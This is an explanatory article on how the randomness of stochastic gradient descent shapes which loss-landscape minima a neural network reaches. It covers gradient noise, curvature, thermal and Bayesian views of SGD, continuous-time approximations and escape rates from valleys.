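# How the randomness of stochastic gradient descent determines which minima a neural network reaches

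## Training as a random draw of weights

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic method for training neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes those weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The method is stochastic, or partly random, because each step uses only a few randomly chosen examples. It derives from a statistical procedure that Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published in 1951. Later that decade, Frank Rosenblatt used SGD to train the perceptron, an early neural network.

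Two SGD runs with the same data, network design and settings usually end at different weights, even when both fit the data equally well. A trained network is therefore one of many that the procedure could have produced. This matters because networks that make the same predictions on every training example can still differ on new ones.

### The SGD update

Let θ stand for all the weights together, f(x; θ) for the network's output on an input x, and y for the correct answer. A loss function ℓ scores the error on one example, and the training loss is the average over all N examples:

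L(θ) = (1/N) × Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; θ))

Researchers picture the training loss as a loss landscape, in which each setting of the weights is a location and the loss is its height. With two weights, this is an ordinary landscape of hills and valleys. A large language model has billions of weights, so its landscape has billions of dimensions, and intuitions from the two-dimensional picture sometimes fail.

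The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per weight. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so a short step the opposite way lowers the loss. Computing it exactly takes a pass through every training example, which costs too much to do at each step. SGD instead uses a minibatch, a random subset of B examples, and averages the gradient over those alone:

new weights = old weights − η × minibatch gradient

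The factor η is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. One can split the minibatch gradient into two parts:

minibatch gradient = full gradient + gradient noise

The gradient noise is simply the error that comes from looking at B examples rather than all of them. If every example is equally likely to enter the minibatch, the noise averages to zero, and a batch four times as large roughly halves its typical size. (Most software shuffles the data and works through it in order, so the noise at successive steps is not quite independent.)

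Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and two training examples with losses ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ − 3)². The average loss is lowest at θ = 2, where the full gradient is zero, so gradient descent on the full data would stop there. SGD with a batch size of one keeps moving because the gradient at θ = 2 is +1 for the first example and −1 for the second. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the next step lands on 1.9 or 2.1, depending on which example is drawn.

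Most large models are trained with refinements of this rule. Momentum replaces the current gradient with a decaying sum of past gradients, so steps in a consistent direction build up and steps that alternate in sign partly cancel. With a decay factor of 0.9, the sum effectively spans about ten steps. Adam, which dates from 2014, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and moves the weight by η times the first average divided by the square root of the second. A weight whose gradient is steadily 0.001 therefore moves about as fast as one whose gradient is steadily 1. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes AdamW, a variant that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, as the standard optimizer for language models. Because Adam rescales the noise along with the gradient, results about plain SGD do not automatically apply to it.

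A newer optimizer, Muon, has recently begun to replace Adam. Muon handles each weight matrix as a whole and makes its momentum matrix approximately orthogonal, which evens out the strength of the update across the matrix's directions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a large Chinese language model, used Muon for most of the network and kept AdamW for a few components such as the word embeddings and the output layer. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) replaced Adam in the embeddings and the output layer too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the GLM models as also using Muon. Much of the theory about which minima SGD tends to reach predates this shift.

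### Valleys, curvature and flat directions

A critical point is a point where the full gradient is zero. It can be a minimum, a maximum, or a saddle point, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Telling these apart requires the curvature, which is given by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Each eigenvalue of the Hessian is the curvature along one direction. The loss curves upward along directions with positive eigenvalues and downward along those with negative ones. A direction with an eigenvalue of zero is degenerate, meaning that the loss does not change along it to second order.

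Sharpness measures how strongly the loss curves around a point, and a flat minimum is one with low sharpness. Some authors define sharpness as the largest Hessian eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the steepest direction, and others as the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues. The two measures can give different results, since a point with one very steep direction and millions of flat ones has a large top eigenvalue but possibly a modest trace.

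In real networks, the loss is nearly flat in most directions. For an image classifier with 28 million weights and 50,000 training images, *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) reports a spectrum with a large concentration of eigenvalues at zero and a few large outliers, arguably as many as there are image classes. The concentration is plausible because, with ten output numbers per image, 50,000 images impose at most 500,000 conditions on the 28 million weights. The same spectra sometimes contain negative eigenvalues, so training need not end at a true minimum. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, attributes the eigenvalue pattern to a nearby, highly symmetric configuration whose symmetry the actual network slightly breaks.

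A valley, or basin, is a connected region of low loss that higher loss separates from other such regions. The simplest landscape with two of them has one weight and this loss:

L(θ) = the smaller of ½(θ + 2)² and ½ × 25(θ − 2)²

One valley is wide, with its bottom at θ = −2 and curvature 1, and the other is narrow, with its bottom at θ = 2 and curvature 25. The loss is zero at both bottoms and rises to about 5.6 between them, at θ = 4/3. The region with loss below 0.5 is 2 units across in the wide valley and 0.4 in the narrow one.

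It is harder to say where one valley ends when a network has millions of weights. The usual test is to move in a straight line from one trained network to another and record how far the loss rises above its level at the two ends. This rise is called the loss barrier. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) uses this test, but notes that earlier theory and experiments suggest that curved low-loss paths may join most or even all minima. Saying that two networks are in "different valleys" therefore means only that there is a barrier on the straight line between them, which is a weaker claim than the one-dimensional picture suggests.

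### Where the randomness comes from

Minibatches are only one source of chance in a training run. Computers produce most of the others with a pseudo-random generator, a formula whose output looks random but depends only on a starting number called the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence and so the same choices, though *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that everything else in the computing environment must also stay the same.

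| Source | What varies | Does a seed fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The random starting value of each weight | Yes |
| Data order | Which examples share a minibatch, and when | Yes |
| Data augmentation | Random changes to the examples, such as flipping an image | Yes |
| Dropout | Which neurons the software switches off at a given step | Yes |
| Hardware arithmetic | The order in which a chip adds up long sums | No |

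The order of addition, in the last row, matters because chips store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0, because the inner sum rounds back to −100,000,000. A graphics processor splits a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes, and in many standard routines the pieces are added in an order that changes from one execution to the next. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured a difference of 0.003% in one such operation. Setting a seed does not control this order. In the library they tested, the user can only switch the behavior off, which reduces speed by about 15%.

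Training tends to amplify such tiny differences. When Summers and Dinneen changed one initial weight by the smallest amount the number format allows, training produced a measurably different network.

Whether fixing the seeds makes a training run repeatable depends on the hardware. In the setup of *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), fixing the seeds for initial weights, data order and augmentation gave the same network every time. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), repeated runs agreed perfectly on an ordinary processor, but on other chips hardware effects caused some disagreement even after the experimenters removed every other source of randomness.

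*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism, where a computation gives the same result each time on one machine, from reproducibility, where it gives the same bits on any machine. A CPU, an NVIDIA chip and an Apple chip generate three different random sequences from the same seed, and a conventional data loader changes the order of the batches when the number of parallel workers changes. To prevent this, the team fixed the order of every sum, computed each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence, and defined the data order independently of the hardware. Anyone can then recompute a single training step of their 1.6-billion-weight language model on a home computer and compare it bit for bit with the original.

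The DeepSeek-V4 developers likewise removed the order effects from their training software, mainly because a repeatable run is easier to debug. They also round some gradients up or down at random, a method called stochastic rounding, which is a source of randomness missing from the table.

### The distribution over final weights

Kwok and colleagues write training as a deterministic map that takes the initial weights θ₀ and all the random factors ξ₁, …, ξ_T at steps 1 to T, and returns the final weights θ_T. Because θ₀ and the ξ's vary in practice, θ_T has a probability distribution, and each training run is one draw from it. The distribution depends on the training data, the network's architecture, the optimizer, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of steps. It covers separate runs of finite length, and it need not match the stationary distribution, which is the spread of weights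 that a single run with fixed settings would settle into if it went on forever.

People who use a network care about its function, the output it gives for each input, and many different sets of weights give the same function. Swapping two neurons in the same hidden layer (a layer between input and output), along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the list of weights but leaves every output the same. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10^3,498 such rearrangements for a small network with three layers of 512 neurons, and 10^55,109 for ResNet50, a common image classifier. The usual random start does not distinguish between the neurons of a layer, so SGD is equally likely to reach any of these rearrangements. Two runs can therefore end far apart in weight space but produce the same function.

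Other weight changes that preserve the network's function are continuous. Many networks use neurons that pass positive signals on and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying such a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function the same. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, have larger families of equivalent weights. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) explain in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* that in the attention layers, one can transform the "query" matrix by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the "key" matrix.

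These equivalences explain many of the degenerate directions, and they complicate the notion of sharpness. For example, a network with two weights, a and w, might output a × w × x and have the loss ½(aw − 1)². Every pair with aw = 1 has zero loss and computes the same function. The Hessian at such a point has one eigenvalue of zero, along the curve of solutions, and one equal to a² + w². The sharpness by either measure is 2 at a = w = 1 and about 100 at a = 10 and w = 0.1, so it depends on the particular weights and not just on the function they compute.

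The probability that training produces a given function is the total probability of all the final weights that compute it. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) estimated such probabilities directly in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained between 10,000 and a million small networks from random starts, stopping each one when it first classified the whole training set correctly. They then counted how often each pattern of answers on a separate test set appeared, treating two networks as the same function if they agreed on the test set, even if they differed on other inputs. Switching between optimizers, including Adam, changed the resulting distribution slightly but measurably.

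When many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, training is still more likely to reach some of them than others. The training loss can't explain why, because it is the same for all of these settings. Machine-learning researchers call the explanation the inductive bias of training. Quintin, in a roundup of papers for the forum LessWrong, uses the term for whatever makes a training process favor some kinds of model over others when they fit the data equally well.

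In the landscape with two valleys, the chance of reaching the wide valley depends on the procedure. Gradient descent that starts at a random point between −4 and 4 and follows the full gradient in very small steps reaches the wide valley from every start to the left of 4/3, or two times in three. Drawing weights at random from the same interval and keeping only those with loss below 0.5 gives the wide valley five times in six. An idealized sampler that adds equally strong noise in every direction, of the kind that *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) analyzes, also gives five in six when the noise is weak. SGD matches none of these procedures exactly. Its steps are not very small, and its noise comes from the training examples, so the strength of the noise varies with position and direction.

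## How minibatch noise behaves near a minimum

With a fixed learning rate, minibatch noise keeps the weights moving around a minimum. In one dimension, a few lines of algebra show how far they spread.

Place the minimum at θ = 0 and let the loss be ½hθ², where h is the curvature. The full gradient is then hθ. Let ξ be the gradient noise, with mean zero and variance s, independent from one step to the next. The SGD update becomes

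new θ = (1 − ηh)θ − ηξ

Each step shrinks the distance from the minimum by the factor 1 − ηh and then adds a random kick. The variance V of θ across many runs follows the same pattern, with both factors squared:

new V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²s

V stops changing when the shrinkage and the kick cancel. Setting the new V equal to the old one and solving gives

V = ηs / (h(2 − ηh))

The formula holds only if ηh lies between 0 and 2. If ηh is greater than 2, every step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away than it started. If ηh is much smaller than 2, V is close to ηs/(2h). The earlier problem with two training examples has h = 1, s = 1 and η = 0.1, so SGD scatters around θ = 2 with a variance of 0.053, which corresponds to a typical distance of 0.23 from the minimum.

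The spread also raises the loss above its minimum, by ½hV on average. With η = 0.01, the results are:

| Curvature h | Noise variance s | Variance of θ | Average excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0050 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0053 | 0.026 |

The variance takes roughly 1/(2ηh) steps to settle. With η = 0.01, this is 5 steps for h = 10, 50 steps for h = 1, and 50,000 steps for h = 0.001. Since the loss of a real network is nearly flat in most directions, a training run may end long before the variance settles in most of them.

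### When one temperature describes SGD

Physicists model a small particle in a fluid with Langevin dynamics. A force pulls the particle downhill in energy, while collisions push it equally hard in all directions. After a long time, the probability density of finding the particle at θ is proportional to exp(−L(θ)/T), where L is the energy and T the temperature. In a quadratic valley, the particle's position along a direction with curvature h has variance T/h, and the average excess energy in that direction is T/2 regardless of h.

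The first two rows of the table fit this description with T = ηs/2 = 0.005. The sharp direction has a tenth of the variance and about the same excess loss. SGD therefore samples approximately like a physical system at a fixed temperature if the noise is equally strong in every direction and at every point, and the steps are small.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh proposed in 2011, enforces these conditions by adding artificial noise of equal strength in all directions. The variance of the artificial noise is proportional to the step size, while the variance of the minibatch noise is proportional to the step size squared, so the artificial noise dominates once the steps are small enough. However, the method explores slowly when the steps are small.

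No single temperature describes both directions in the third row. If the noise variance is ten times larger in the direction with ten times the curvature, that direction behaves as if it were ten times hotter. The weights then have almost the same variance in both directions.

### Gradient noise and curvature

With many weights, a covariance matrix describes the strength of the noise. Its diagonal entries are the noise variances for each weight, and its other entries measure how the noise in different weights varies together. If C is the covariance matrix for single examples, a minibatch of B independently drawn examples has noise covariance C/B.

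Linear regression shows why C should resemble the Hessian. For a prediction θx and a loss of ½(θx − y)², the gradient on one example is the input x times the error θx − y, and the curvature is x². If the errors at the minimum have variance σ² and do not depend on x, the variance of the gradients is σ² times the average of x², which is the curvature of the average loss. With several inputs, the directions in which the inputs vary a lot therefore have both high curvature and high gradient noise.

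*TPV* (2025) derives a similar proportionality between the traces of the two matrices near a minimum and notes that earlier derivations typically relied on assumptions such as linear networks or unlimited fresh data. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) proves the proportionality direction by direction, up to constant factors, for the model it studies.

V also depends on the factor σ². A network with enough weights can fit every training example exactly, and then the errors and the noise both vanish at the minimum and V is zero. *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part II* (2021) calls both uniform noise and Hessian-shaped noise inadequate for machine learning. It shows that in a toy model whose noise scales with the loss, SGD can converge to a minimum even if the learning rate is never reduced.

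Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. For this loss, researchers have often treated C as equal to the Hessian near a minimum. That holds if the network's probabilities match the true frequencies of the labels. But Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) point out in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* that each training example has one fixed label, so a perfect match would require a probability of 1 on every correct label, which no finite weights achieve. C and the Hessian also have different units, since doubling the loss function doubles the Hessian but quadruples C.

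Zhang and colleagues instead derive that C is proportional to the average of the squared single-example Hessians, whereas the ordinary Hessian averages them without squaring them. They treat the difference between two similar examples as equivalent to a small change in the weights, so the difference between their gradients is roughly one example's Hessian times that change. Computing the variance squares this difference, and therefore squares the Hessian.

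To test this, they trained small networks and measured noise variance and curvature along the 1,000 sharpest directions of individual fully connected layers. The noise variance followed a power of the curvature, with an exponent close to 1 for squared error and up to about 1.4 for cross-entropy. With an exponent of 1.4, a direction ten times sharper has 25 times the noise variance. In the example with η = 0.01, the sharper direction would have about 26 times the excess loss of the flat one. Its spread would also be larger, which reverses the thermal pattern. The exponent differs between layers, so no single power law describes a whole network.

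The directions of the noise covariance C match those of the Hessian closely but not exactly. For an image classifier trained with cross-entropy, Zhang and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.066 between the noise in different Hessian directions, compared with about 0.2 after they rotated the noise at random.

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) raise a more radical objection to the thermal picture in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*. They prove that SGD generally minimizes the average of a potential that differs from the training loss, together with a term that depends on how spread out the weights are. They also conclude that in deep networks, SGD's most likely paths near critical points resemble closed loops, or limit cycles, rather than Brownian motion, the jitter of a particle in a fluid. SGD therefore does not settle at a point, even in the loose sense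 of jittering around one. They attribute this to very uneven noise, since the covariance matrix of the minibatch gradients can have a rank as low as 1% of its dimension.

In an exactly quadratic valley with constant noise, however, the weights circulate only if C and the Hessian have different eigenvectors. Measurements by Zhang and colleagues suggest that the mismatch is small in the sharpest directions, so any circulation close to a minimum may be weak in those directions. It could be stronger farther out, where the noise and the curvature change from place to place.

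In *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026) tested this behavior directly on a tiny language model with 6.6 million weights. They trained it on Wikipedia text, refined it briefly with the full gradient, and started 50 independent SGD runs from that point. They then tracked how far the runs spread apart along the 20 sharpest directions.

At each of three learning rates, the spread leveled off at nearly the same value in all 20 directions, and this value was proportional to the learning rate. A fixed temperature would have given less spread in sharper directions. The nearly equal spread instead matches noise variance proportional to curvature, as in the first and third rows of the table. It does not obviously fit an exponent of 1.4, though 20 directions of a whole network are hard to compare with 1,000 directions of a single layer.

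For nearly flat directions, Ignashin and colleagues predict that the variance keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps, without reaching a stationary distribution. They saw this in a smaller model, where they could compute the exact Hessian. The larger test covered only sharp directions.

### The continuous-time approximation

Much of the theory replaces SGD's separate steps with a stochastic differential equation, which describes smooth motion plus continuous random jitter:

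dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √((η/B) C(θ)) dW

Here ∇L is the full gradient, and dW is the random increment of Brownian motion over a short time dt. Each SGD step corresponds to a time of η in the equation and adds noise with covariance η²C/B. There are 1/η steps per unit of time, so the noise covariance per unit of time is (η/B)C. The ratio η/B therefore serves as the noise scale. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves the equation unchanged, but SGD then covers the same time in half as many steps.

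In the one-dimensional valley, the equation gives V = ηs/(2h), which is about 5% too low when ηh = 0.1 and half the true value when ηh = 1.

*Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) explains that such an equation counts as a valid approximation if the gap between it and the discrete algorithm stays within a formal bound. The simplest equation that meets this standard can have no noise term, so meeting it does not guarantee that an equation captures the effects of noise. *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) also requires the model's noise to have the same shape as SGD's. This matters most when training on a fixed data set, where the noise may be absent in many directions.

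According to *The alignment property of SGD noise* (2022), the continuous equation models SGD well only for a finite time and a small learning rate. A stationary distribution, however, describes behavior as time goes to infinity, so *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part II* treats stationary distributions from the equation as heuristic evidence about SGD.

In *On the validity of modeling SGD with stochastic differential equations* (2021), Li, Malladi and Arora examined when the equation holds. One way to check is to simulate the equation in very fine steps and compare the result with SGD. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) describes such a comparison, which looked for deviations at large η/B. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) reports another, with simulation steps ten times smaller than those of SGD. The simulation and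 SGD agreed qualitatively on training loss, test loss and two measures of how simple the learned features were. But the experimenters chose the noise strength separately for each setting to match the SGD run, so the agreement provides little evidence about whether the equation predicts that strength.

The equation can also be wrong about whether the weights stay near the minimum at all. In most problems, the curvature varies from one minibatch to the next. If its mean is h and its variance is Γ, Ignashin and colleagues find that the stationary variance becomes

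V = ηs / (h(2 − ηh) − ηΓ)

where s is the noise variance at the minimum itself. The continuous equation gives ηs / (2h − ηΓ) instead. Consider fitting a single weight v with the loss (vx − y)² and a batch size of one, where x has a standard normal distribution. The mean curvature is 2 and its variance is 8. The continuous equation then predicts a finite spread for any learning rate below 1/2, while the true limit is 1/3. At a learning rate of 0.4, the continuous equation predicts that the weight settles down, but in actual SGD its mean squared distance from the minimum grows by about 32% per step.

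The equation's noise is also Gaussian, so it follows a bell curve and very large values are extremely rare. The usual justification is the central limit theorem, by which an average of many independent quantities tends toward a bell curve unless extreme values are too common. Samuel Smith and Quoc Le checked this for one randomly chosen weight of an untrained network in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*. The distribution of gradients on single examples had two separate peaks, while the distribution of averages over 30 examples had one peak and a slight skew.

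Other researchers have reported heavy-tailed noise, in which very large values are much more common than under a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* (2020) attributes the disagreement to what researchers measured. They found heavy tails when they pooled the gradients of different weights at one moment, but the noise looked much closer to Gaussian when they compared gradients across minibatches. The comparison across minibatches is the relevant one, because gradient noise is the variation between minibatches. Pooling weights can produce heavy tails simply because some weights have much larger gradients than others.

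The weights can have a heavy-tailed distribution even when the noise is Gaussian. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025) show this in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* for the same one-weight regression in continuous time. The noise grows as v moves away from the minimum, so a large excursion makes further large steps likely. The probability of a large excursion therefore falls off as a power of the distance, with an exponent that depends on η/B.

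### Constant-rate SGD as Bayesian inference

Bayesian statistics assigns a probability to every setting of the weights given the data, rather than selecting one best setting. This distribution is called the posterior. If the loss L(θ) is the average negative log-probability of the data, plus a suitable term for prior beliefs about the weights, the posterior is proportional to exp(−N × L(θ)), where N is the number of training examples. This is the distribution of a physical system with temperature 1/N. Sampling from the posterior usually takes a lot of computation, so it would be convenient if ordinary SGD did it.

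Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out how close SGD can come. They make four assumptions:

- The gradient noise is Gaussian.
- Its covariance C stays roughly constant over the region that SGD visits.
- The steps are small enough for the continuous equation to hold.
- The loss in that region is quadratic, with positive curvature in every direction.

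The stationary distribution is then a bell curve centered on the minimum, and its covariance matrix Σ satisfies

ΣH + HΣ = (η/B) C

where H is the Hessian. In one dimension, this reduces to V = ηs/(2h). The posterior is also a bell curve around the minimum, but with covariance H⁻¹/N. What remains is to choose the learning rate that brings the first close to the second. Mandt and colleagues measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For D weights, the best constant learning rate is

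η = 2 × (B/N) × D / trace(C)

The last factor is one over the average noise variance per weight. With an average variance of 1, a batch size of 100 and 50,000 examples, the best learning rate is 0.004.

How closely SGD can match the posterior depends on the shape of the gradient noise. For example, two directions with curvatures 1 and 10 have posterior variances of 1/N and 0.1/N. If the noise variance in each direction equals the curvature, SGD at the best constant learning rate has a variance of about 0.18/N in both. That is 5.5 times too small in the flat direction and 1.8 times too large in the sharp one, and no single learning rate can match both posterior variances.

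Replacing the learning rate with the matrix (2B/N)C⁻¹ makes an exact match possible. The steps are then small in directions where the noise is strong and large where it is weak. This requires noise in every direction, since C otherwise has no inverse. It is also impractical for large networks, because C has a trillion entries when the network has a million weights. Using only the diagonal of C takes much less computation, but makes the match approximate again.

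Momentum scales the distribution without changing its shape. A decay factor of 0.9 multiplies Σ by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, just as a tenfold learning rate would. Mandt and colleagues also find that stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics with a constant step size overestimates the width of the posterior, because some minibatch noise remains in addition to the artificial noise.

Their formula for Σ closely predicted the measured spread in a linear regression on wine-quality data. The assumptions are reasonable for such a model because its loss is exactly quadratic and has a single minimum. A large neural network with many flat directions violates the fourth assumption.

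Ziyin and colleagues give an example in which the approximation fails completely. Consider again the network with two weights, now called u and w, and output u × w × x, in which opposite rescalings of the weights cancel out. Let g be the derivative of the minibatch loss with respect to the product uw. The gradient for u is then wg and the gradient for w is ug, so after one SGD step

new (u² − w²) = (u² − w²)(1 − η²g²)

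With full-batch training, g goes to zero at a minimum and the difference between u² and w² remains. With minibatches and noisy labels, g is rarely zero, so for a small learning rate the difference keeps shrinking toward zero. In the long run, the weights lie only on the two lines in the plane where |u| = |w|. The posterior covers the entire plane and gives those lines zero probability, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior and SGD's long-run distribution is infinite in both directions.

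The divergence is infinite only in the limit, because a finite run never quite reaches the two lines. It also compares distributions over weights, while the function depends only on the product uw. SGD's distribution over that product also differs from the posterior, though it could be much closer. Ziyin and colleagues find that the most likely value of the product generally coincides with the minimum of the loss only as η/B goes to zero. They suggest removing such symmetries from a model before using SGD for Bayesian inference.

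### The noise scale and the evidence for a minimum

Smith and Le apply Bayesian reasoning to the choice between minima. Their noise scale is approximately ηN/B, where N is the number of training examples. N appears because the scale is proportional to the ratio of SGD's temperature, which is proportional to η/B, to the posterior's temperature, which is 1/N. For a fixed data set, this scale differs from η/B only by a constant factor.

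The Bayesian evidence for a minimum is the total posterior weight of its valley, before normalization. A valley can have high evidence because it is deep or because it is wide. When the loss is approximately quadratic around the minimum,

−log(evidence) ≈ total cost at the minimum + ½ × Σ log(κᵢ/λ)

The total cost is the loss summed over all examples plus a penalty on large weights. The κᵢ are the curvatures of this cost, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A direction in which the data add no curvature has κ = λ and contributes nothing to the evidence. Rescaling the weights changes the curvatures, but if the penalty changes to match, the ratios κᵢ/λ stay the same. The evidence depends on the curvatures only through these ratios, so it avoids the problem that sharpness changes with how the weights are parameterized.

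If two equally deep valleys have curvatures 1 and 25, the wide one has √25 = 5 times the evidence of the narrow one, which gives the earlier probability of five in six for the wide valley. A small difference in depth can outweigh a large difference in width, because the total loss sums over all examples. With 1,000 examples, the narrow valley has equal evidence if its average loss is lower by 0.0016.

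A sampler reaches each valley in proportion to its evidence if it takes very small steps, its noise is uniform, constant and at the posterior's temperature, and it runs long enough to cross between valleys many times. Smith and Le prove this for Langevin dynamics and acknowledge that minibatch noise is neither uniform nor constant. They extend the result to SGD by analogy, supported by earlier experiments in which small batches led to wider minima. The analogy predicts a best batch size for test accuracy, because SGD needs enough noise to steer it toward wide valleys but not so much that it can't enter deep ones. If batch size affects accuracy through the noise scale, the best batch size should grow in proportion to the learning rate and the number of examples.

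Smith and Le tested this on handwritten digits with a network of 800 hidden neurons. With 1,000 training images, there was a best batch size, and it grew in proportion to the learning rate across two orders of magnitude. It also grew in proportion to the number of images once there were more than about 20,000, and it increased with momentum by roughly the predicted factor of 1/(1 − m), where m is the decay factor. Test accuracy fell rapidly at learning rates above about 3, which they attribute to steps too large for the continuous equation to hold.

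These results support the noise scale more than the evidence. Smith and Le computed the evidence only for a logistic regression with 785 parameters, which has a single minimum, so training could not choose between minima. They could not compute it for the neural network. When they trained the network with a penalty on large weights, the advantage of small batches shrank considerably, and full-batch training eventually performed about as well as small-batch training on the test images.

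## Leaving one valley for another, and when the choice becomes final

Noise can steer SGD toward wide valleys only while SGD still moves between valleys. If a run never leaves the first valley it enters, its initial weights and first steps determine where it ends up. This steering therefore depends on how long SGD takes to leave a valley and when in training it stops moving between them.

### Escape under uniform noise

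In 1940, the physicist Hendrik Kramers worked out how long a particle stays in a valley when random collisions push it equally hard in all directions. The easiest way out is over a saddle point, like a mountain pass. In one dimension, the average escape time is

escape time ≈ 2π / √(h × k) × exp(ΔL/T)

Here ΔL is the height of the pass above the bottom of the valley, T is the temperature, h is the curvature at the bottom, and k is the size of the downward curvature at the pass. Time is in the units of the continuous equation, in which one SGD step lasts η.

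The height of the barrier has by far the largest effect on escape time. Doubling it from 10T to 20T makes the escape take about 22,000 times longer. Escape time depends on the curvature at the bottom of the valley only through its square root. In the landscape with two valleys of curvature 1 and 25, the barrier is equally high from both sides, so the particle escapes the narrow valley only five times faster than the wide one. This factor of five matches the ratio of their Bayesian evidence.

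### Noise that follows the curvature

SGD's noise is stronger in directions where the loss curves more. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama's *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* repeats Kramers's calculation for noise whose covariance equals the Hessian divided by the batch size. The result is

escape time ≈ (2π/k) × exp[(2B × ΔL/η) × (q/h + (1 − q)/k)]

where h and k are now the curvatures along the direction of escape, and q is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the path. The curvature h has moved inside the exponential because a sharper valley has stronger noise, and so behaves as if it were hotter. "Sharp" here refers to the curvature along the way out, which need not be the largest Hessian eigenvalue.

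Suppose the batch size is 100, the learning rate 0.1, the barrier height 0.1 and q one half. The part of the exponent that contains h is then 100/h. It equals 10 for a valley with curvature 10 and 5 for one with curvature 20, so SGD leaves the sharper valley about 150 times sooner. Under uniform noise in one dimension, doubling the curvature would make the escape only 1.4 times faster.

The escape time also depends exponentially on B/η, the ratio of batch size to learning rate. If k is 10 as well, the valley with curvature 10 has a total exponent of 20. Doubling the batch size raises it to 40, so escape takes about 500 million times longer. Xie and colleagues conclude that large-batch training usually stops long before it has searched enough valleys to find a flat one.

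They make three assumptions that are standard in physics: the loss is nearly quadratic around the minimum and the pass, SGD settles into the valley before leaving it, and the noise is weak compared with the barrier. If SGD also crosses back and forth many times, the probability that it is in a given valley is proportional to the time it takes to escape that valley. The covariance assumption is less secure, because Zhang and colleagues found that noise can grow faster than curvature in networks trained with cross-entropy.

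Xie and colleagues tested the formula on a ten-dimensional function and on small networks, one of which was trained to identify the copyists of a medieval Bible. They simulated 100 escapes for each setting. The logarithm of the escape rate changed linearly with B and with 1/η, as the formula predicts.

To test the effect of sharpness, they made a valley c times sharper by multiplying every weight by √c inside the loss function. For plain SGD, this gives the same path, apart from its scale, as multiplying the learning rate by c, so the experiment repeats the test of the learning rate and does not compare two different valleys in the same landscape.

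### Noise that shrinks with the loss

With squared error, gradient noise also shrinks as the network fits its training data better. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, derive a noise covariance of approximately (2L/B) × H near a minimum, where L is the current loss, B the batch size and H the Hessian. They assume that a change in the weights does not systematically move the output more on examples with large errors. In two image classifiers, they find that the total noise becomes roughly proportional to the loss late in training.

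This changes the form of the escape rate, which is one over the average escape time:

escape rate ≈ √(h × k)/(2π) × (loss at the pass / loss at the minimum)^−(B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2)

Here n is the number of directions with large curvature, and the theory treats the remaining directions as flat. The ratio of the two losses now matters, not their difference. Suppose B/(ηh) is 10 and n is 10, so the exponent is −6. If the loss is 0.1 at the minimum and 0.2 at the pass, the ratio is 2 and the last factor is 1/64. If the loss is 0.01 at the minimum and 0.11 at the pass, the barrier is just as high, but the ratio is 11 and the factor is about 1 in 1.8 million.

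| Noise | Main influence on the escape time | Escape from a minimum with zero loss |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (Kramers) | Barrier height / temperature | Possible |
| Follows the curvature (Xie and colleagues) | Barrier height × B/η, divided by curvature | Possible |
| Follows the curvature and the loss (Mori and colleagues) | Ratio of the losses, raised to a power | Impossible |

Both theories predict that SGD leaves sharp valleys sooner than flat ones. Mori and colleagues also predict that it leaves valleys with many steep directions sooner, and that a valley is stable only if n, the number of steep directions, is less than 2(B/(ηh) + 1), which is 22 in the example.

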